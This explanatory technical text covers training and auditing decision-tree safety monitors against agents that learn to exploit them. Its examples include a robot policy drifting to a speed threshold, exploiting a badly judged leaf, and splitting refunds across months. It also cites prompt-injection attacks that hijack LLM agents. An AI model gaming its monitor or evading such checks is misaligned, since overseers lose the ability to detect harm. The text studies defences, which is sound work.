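Engineers can make a tree's verdicts harder to flip by scoring each possible split on how well it would perform if examples near the threshold crossed to the wrong side. This helps against sensor noise and small alterations. But a policy can also change its behavior a lot during training, so the monitor's features and data matter at least as much.

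### Choosing splits by their worst case

Chen and colleagues worked out the basic method in 2019. For each candidate threshold, their program finds the examples within ε of it, since only these can cross. It scores each split by the crossings that would hurt it most, then picks the split with the best score. With m examples near the threshold, there are 2^m combinations of crossings, too many to check, so for boosted trees the program tries only four: no example crosses, all end up on the low side, all end up on the high side, or all swap sides.

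Suppose 100 of the delivery robot's trips give these counts, the candidate threshold is 5 metres, and readings can shift by 0.3:

| Distance (metres) | Trips with an accident | Safe trips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4.7 | 40 | 5 |
| 4.7 to 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 to 5.3 | 0 | 7 |
| Above 5.3 | 5 | 35 |

If the tree flags everything below 5 metres, it classifies 90 trips correctly. That falls to 83 if all 15 nearby trips end up on the near side, 82 if they end up on the far side, and 75 if they swap. The threshold's robust score is therefore 75. A threshold that classifies 86 correctly at first and 80 in the worst case would beat it, although ordinary training would choose 5 metres. (The real program compares training losses, not counts.)

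The gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy vary a lot between data sets. On handwritten digits, the average change a search needed to flip a verdict rose from 0.072 to 0.373, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy stayed at 98%. On a set of RNA records, the smallest change that flips a verdict grew only from 0.034 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88%.

Considering only four cases can miss the worst one, so Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, trained with a guaranteed bound instead. They used the simple bound from the section on proofs, which adds up the values of the most damaging leaf an input can reach in each tree. Each new tree has to reduce the resulting bound on the training examples' worst-case loss. If each tree has only one split, it reads a single feature, so the program can compute the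 exact worst case by finding the worst change to each feature separately and adding up the effects.

Ordinary boosted trees misclassified 81% of breast-cancer test cases under the worst permitted change, when each feature could shift by up to 0.3. Chen and colleagues' method reduced this to 13.1% and Andriushchenko and Hein's to 6.6%, and all three models misclassified 0.7% of unaltered cases. On diabetes records, Andriushchenko and Hein's method reduced worst-case errors from 55.2% to 35.7% but raised errors on unaltered cases from 22.7% to 27.3%. Its training time can also grow with the square of the number of examples.

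Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared these methods with newer ones on six data sets. Groot, one of the newer methods, finds the best worst-case split exactly, in constant time per candidate. These are the median results on card-fraud data, where robust accuracy is the share of cases with a correct verdict that no permitted change can flip:

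| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Forest trained with Groot | 0.77 | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Forest trained with Chen and colleagues' method | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, Chen and colleagues' method | 0.74 | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Boosted stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein's method | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2,823 s |

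Groot comes within two percentage points of the most robust model in about a thousandth of the training time. But forests trained with the two fast methods took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, so verification may take up most of the computing time. On three of the six data sets, an ordinary forest with settings tuned for robustness was about as robust as the hardened ones.

Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust only because it gives the most common verdict nearly every time. A safety monitor that did this would approve nearly everything, so engineers should check separately how many violations a hardened monitor catches.

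For the delivery robot, robust training makes the badly judged leaf in the brightest aisles less likely. An accident at a brightness of 0.93 could cross into that leaf, so training no longer treats the leaf as free of accidents. Robust training does not prevent drift to an edge, because the robot can still drive at the threshold on every trip.

### Moving the threshold inward

The simplest remedy for drift to an edge is a buffer. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the robot's accident rate at the edge from 4.1% to 2.4% and its speed by an eighth. Lowering it to 0.6 instead reduces the accident rate to 1.3% and the speed by a quarter. Because harm rises with the fourth power of speed, the first part of the buffer removes the most harm.

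A buffer also protects against sensor errors. With the noisy speed sensor from the earlier example, a robot travelling at 0.8 passes the speed check on half its readings if the threshold is 0.8, but on only 2.3% if the threshold is 0.76.

Lowering the speed threshold doesn't fix the badly judged leaf, because the tree passes any speed there. Engineers could instead apply the buffer to every feature, so that a state passes only if every state within 0.05 of it would also pass. This removes the badly judged leaf completely, because the leaf covers only brightness levels above 0.95. The programs that compute a robustness radius can run this check. However, speeds between 0.75 and 0.8 would no longer pass in ordinary aisles, and the buffer would not eliminate wide regions where the tree wrongly passes states. For example, the three-leaf tree, trained only on slow robots, passed a robot moving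 at 12 metres per second with a radius of 4 metres, and no reasonable buffer would catch that.

### Scores that cannot fall as danger grows

Monotonic constraints apply to changes of any size. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, define the constraint for a risk score F and a danger sign j:

F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher value of j

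One training method alternates between fitting a classifier and searching for a pair of inputs that breaks a required rule. In one example, the classifier detects web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. These pages often run several background programs called web workers. The search finds that a page with one worker scores higher than an otherwise identical page with three, which breaks the rule. Training then continues with the added constraint that the one-worker page must not score higher than the three-worker page, and the search runs again. When no pair breaks the rule, it holds for every possible input. The classifier is a sum of if-then rules, which resembles a boosted ensemble.

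If the monitor is constrained so that the robot's risk score can't fall as speed rises, it can't flag a speed of 0.85 and pass 0.9 in the same aisle. The constraint removes only holes that have a flagged region on the safer side, which here means at lower speeds, so both earlier holes in the robot example remain. The tree passes every speed in the brightest aisles, and the three-leaf tree passes every speed at distances beyond 5 metres.

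It can also greatly reduce accuracy, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) found in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They compared a standard set of several thousand features with a set of 40 that they had chosen because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to reduce. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected.

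| Features | Model | AUROC | Files that no attack could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| Standard set | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard set | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With the hand-picked features, an attacker's changes can only raise a feature's value, and a monotonic model's score can't fall when its features rise, so no attack can succeed. But the ordinary model was nearly as hard to fool and much more accurate. With the standard features, the monotonic constraint didn't help at all, because an attacker can lower many of their values. For example, some features measure each character's share of a file's text, and adding harmless text lowers the shares of the other characters. A delivery robot could similarly lower its average speed by waiting in an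 empty corner, but it couldn't lower its top speed this way.

A monotonic model still has to classify some inputs as safe, and a strong search can look for the smallest change that produces one. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program evaded all four monotonic tree models for every one of 3,416 malicious PDF files, using at most 15 feature changes each time. The program changed lists of features, not the files themselves, so some of its solutions may not correspond to a working malicious file.

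### Features that are expensive to change

The robot's badly judged leaf exists only because the tree uses brightness, which the robot can change by choosing another aisle. Chen, Wang and colleagues call a feature low-cost if changing it takes almost no time, effort or money. The number of followers on a social-media account is different, because anyone can open an account with few followers but an account with many is expensive.

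Removing every easily changed feature can discard useful information, so Chen, Wang and colleagues propose two compromises. One limits how much such a feature can change the score. The other requires that, if the monitor flags an input with high confidence, such as 98%, no change to these features can clear the flag. Brightness could then still decide a borderline case, but it couldn't clear a high-confidence flag on a robot moving at full speed. The researchers trained a spam account detector to satisfy five such properties at once. Its true positive rate was 5.4% lower than an ordinary XGBoost model's, and its false positive rate was 0.1% higher.

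Engineers can also use recorded attacks to choose the monitor's features. Gimenez and colleagues took 1,033 altered malicious files and kept only the features that none of the alterations had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features resisted 100% of the attacks in their test, up from 81%, and its AUROC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. For an agent, engineers could train a policy against the monitor in a simulator, see which features the policy changes while the harm stays the same, and remove those features. This would protect only against the tricks the policy found. For an existing monitor, engineers could use Naik and colleagues' program, which counts sensitive regions, to estimate how often a change in brightness alone flips a verdict.

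### Rules over a whole history

A rule that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. The customer-service rule described earlier limits each refund to less than $200, so an agent could pay one customer $450 in three refunds of $150. A rule that adds up each customer's refunds over a month would catch this.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested history rules on recorded runs of language-model agents. Its five general rules require approval before a risky action, such as deleting data, sending money or changing a device's settings. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded attacks that combined harmless-looking steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. In just over half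 of the successful attacks, they raised a flag before the final harmful call.

The false alarms occurred mostly because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals. Without them, the rules flagged every risky type of action, as a list of forbidden words would have done. In the banking tasks, where harmless runs often move money too, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

A more specific rule can use information in the log, such as whether a payee's details came from an earlier lookup. But an attacker can write to some of these records. A single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each payee to the particular lookup that returned it, without reducing detection or increasing false alarms.

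The replays used old runs, so no agent had a chance to adapt. Rules based on an agent's past actions also have thresholds. If the monitor adds up refunds by calendar month, training could lead the agent to pay half of a large refund on the 31st and half on the 1st, which keeps each month's total under the threshold.

### Several different trees

Many trees often fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a source of replacements. If someone finds a way to fool the tree in use, its operator can switch to another from the set without retraining.

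The replacement has to disagree with the original on the altered inputs. For two trees f and g,

error of g ≥ error of f − share of inputs on which f and g disagree

If an attack makes the first tree wrong on 60% of the altered inputs, and the second tree disagrees with the first on 10% of them, the second is wrong on at least 50%. Hsu and colleagues altered inputs to fool the best tree, then tested the other trees on those inputs. Trees that had disagreed with the best tree more often on ordinary data usually did better.

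The collection is also fairly stable. After the researchers changed 6% of the training data, more than 80% of the trees still qualified under a slightly looser accuracy limit. But publishing more trees makes it easier to reconstruct the training data, and the trees most useful as replacements reveal the most. An attacker could also target several trees at once. Hsu and colleagues found that this takes a lot of computation, and sometimes no single alteration can fool all the trees.

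Training an agent is different, because its policy adapts to whatever combination of trees sets the penalty, even a random rotation. Spare trees therefore help only if they aren't used to train the agent. Even then, they may share blind spots with the trees that are. The fast trips in the robot's brightest aisles had a 50% chance of being accident-free in the training data, and if they were, every tree trained on that data may have the same blind spot. If three trees were trained on separate sets of 1,000 trips, and the monitor raised a flag when any of them did, it would have this blind spot only if all three sets were accident-free there. The chance of that is 12.5%. It is the same for a single tree trained on all 3,000 trips, so the protection comes from the extra data rather than the number of trees.

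### Retraining on the states the new policy visits

A monitor's training data becomes less relevant as the policy changes. Conditions can also change without an optimizer. Zaro set the alarm thresholds of three network monitors on earlier traffic so that each flagged 1% of normal connections. On later traffic, they flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of normal connections.

The usual remedy is to train the policy, record the states it now visits, measure the harm in those states, add them to the monitor's data, retrain both, and repeat. If the robot drives at full speed in the brightest aisles, 10% of its trips end in an accident. The chance of seeing no accidents in 50 trips is only 0.5%, so the new tree would soon flag that leaf. This is also why Bewley and Lecue's agents did better when a person kept giving feedback during training.

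Rare but severe harm takes much longer to find. If one trip in 10,000 ends in disaster, engineers need about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

How they retrain also matters. Kantchelian and colleagues tried a version of the loop inside boosting, in which each round adds altered inputs that fool the current ensemble. The resulting ensemble was harder to fool by changing only a few features, but Chen and colleagues report that it became easier to fool under the other three measures of size. They attribute this to the first trees, which never learn from the inputs found later but still contribute to the total. This suggests rebuilding the whole ensemble instead of adding new trees to an old one.

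Even full retraining may give only limited protection. Rajhans and Khawarev enlarged their training data by 25% with altered examples and retrained the tree ensemble that had done worst in their tests. Its robustness index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy was still 7% when inputs were altered by the largest amount allowed.

Fixing the monitor's error in the brightest aisles may lead the policy to exploit another leaf with few training examples, perhaps one for very light loads. If the engineers then retrain the monitor without the old data, the first error can return and the cycle can repeat. Keeping all the data prevents this, but the old examples may then outnumber the new ones.

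A worse problem arises when the labels or thresholds depend on the policy. If the engineers label as safe every state that the monitor approved, each round reinforces the last round's mistakes. If the monitor flags the fastest 5% of recent trips, the threshold rises as the robot speeds up, and the flag rate stays at 5% however dangerous the driving becomes. The labels have to come from accidents or another measure of harm that the monitor doesn't influence.

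### Looking for a pile-up

If a policy responds to a threshold, its states may pile up on the approved side. Economists look for the same pattern when people adjust their income to stay below a tax threshold. *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced a test that estimates the density of cases on each side of the threshold and checks for a jump. If nobody is adjusting, the density should change smoothly. McCrary found no jump in popular elections to the US House of Representatives, where candidates can't fine-tune their vote share, but did find one in roll-call votes within the House, where sorting was expected.

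Suppose the robot is partly trained and still exceeds the threshold of 0.8 on some trips. The last column shows what a straight line through the six outer rows predicts:

| Speed | Trips observed | Trips expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.72 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.72–0.74 | 58 | 58 |
| 0.74–0.76 | 56 | 56 |
| 0.76–0.78 | 66 | 54 |
| 0.78–0.80 | 106 | 52 |
| 0.80–0.82 | 12 | 50 |
| 0.82–0.84 | 20 | 48 |
| 0.84–0.86 | 46 | 46 |
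| 0.86–0.88 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.88–0.90 | 42 | 42 |

A rough version of the density test compares the two rows that meet at 0.8. The logarithm of 12/106 is −2.18, with a standard error of about √(1/12 + 1/106) = 0.30. The drop is about seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. McCrary's test refines this comparison by fitting a smooth curve to the density on each side of 0.8.

A bunching estimate measures the size of the pile-up. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public purchasing in Colombia, describes the standard method. It excludes a window around the threshold, fits a smooth curve to the remaining counts, and uses the curve to predict the counts inside the window. In the table, the window runs from 0.76 to 0.84:

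excess below = (66 − 54) + (106 − 52) = 66

missing above = (50 − 12) + (48 − 20) = 66

The excess divided by the average expected count in the two rows below the threshold is 66/53, or about 1.2. The excess matches the gap, so the simplest explanation is that 66 trips slowed down just enough to pass.

*Searching for Smurfs* (2023) applies the idea to money laundering, where criminals may split payments to stay below the amount that triggers an alert. It lists two assumptions behind the estimate: cases move across the threshold in only one direction and by a limited amount, and cases far from the threshold show what the distribution would have been without the threshold.

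Neither assumption is safe for a trained policy. The robot's reward also encourages it to speed up slow trips toward the threshold, and a fully trained robot may make every trip at 0.8, leaving no unaffected trips. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) instead takes the expected distribution from a placebo group. For an agent, the natural comparison is a policy trained for the same task without the monitor.

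### Innocent pile-ups and hidden gaming

A pile-up can have nothing to do with the monitor. The robot might have a preset cruising speed of 0.79, or its software might round speeds to a few values. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) considers the case where a fixed group of observations at the threshold looks exactly like a response to it. One way to tell the two apart is to move the threshold and see whether the pile-up follows. In the Colombian study, the cutoffs change every January and differ between public bodies, which helps with this check. The study also runs the same estimate on types of purchase that have no limit, where it should find no pile-up.

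A real response may also be harmless. If the robot slows a trip from 0.82 to 0.79, the accident rate falls from 4.5% to 3.9%. But if it speeds up a trip from 0.4 to 0.79, the rate rises from about 0.3% to 3.9%. Both trips end up in the same row of the table, so engineers need to know the trips' original speeds to tell whether the buildup of trips there is harmful.

Gaming can also occur without trips piling up at a speed threshold. A robot that has found the badly judged leaf drives at full speed, well away from any speed threshold. With a noisy sensor, the best speed was just under 0.74, so trips may gather there instead of at 0.8. If 40 trips cross the threshold in one direction and 40 others cross in the opposite direction, the movements can cancel out. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that the density test can detect manipulation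 only under an additional assumption about how manipulation works.

A large ensemble may have thousands of thresholds to check, and some will show a jump by chance. It might be simpler to compute the robustness radius of each approved state and see whether small radii are more common than under a policy trained without the monitor.

### Auditing what the monitor approves

The most direct check is to choose approved trips at random and measure the harm. Before training, about 0.8% of the robot's approved trips ended in an accident. After the robot drifted to the threshold, 4.1% did. An audit of 300 trips would find about 2.5 accidents on average before training and 12.3 after the drift. If the engineers investigate whenever an audit finds seven or more accidents, they will detect the drift 96% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time.

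Trees make it easy to decide what to audit. The engineers can count how many trips land in each leaf under the old and new policies. If a leaf with ten training examples now receives half of all trips, it is worth auditing even before anything goes wrong.

When measuring harm is expensive, engineers can use a control model to choose which states to check first. It works best when its data and features differ from the monitor's, because similar models can share blind spots, as the control forests in the chemistry experiments did. The two models may disagree even before optimization, so engineers should measure their disagreement under the old policy and look for an increase.

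All these checks lose value once they influence training. If the engineers penalize pile-ups, the robot can spread its trips between 0.7 and 0.8. If they penalize disagreement with the control model, the robot learns to satisfy both models.

Choosing among finished policies has a similar effect. Suppose the engineers train ten robots that have all drifted to the threshold, audit each on 300 trips, and deploy the one with the fewest accidents. Each robot has a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 33%. A second audit of the chosen robot, on new trips, would catch it 96% of the time, provided the engineers don't respond to a failure by trying the next robot.
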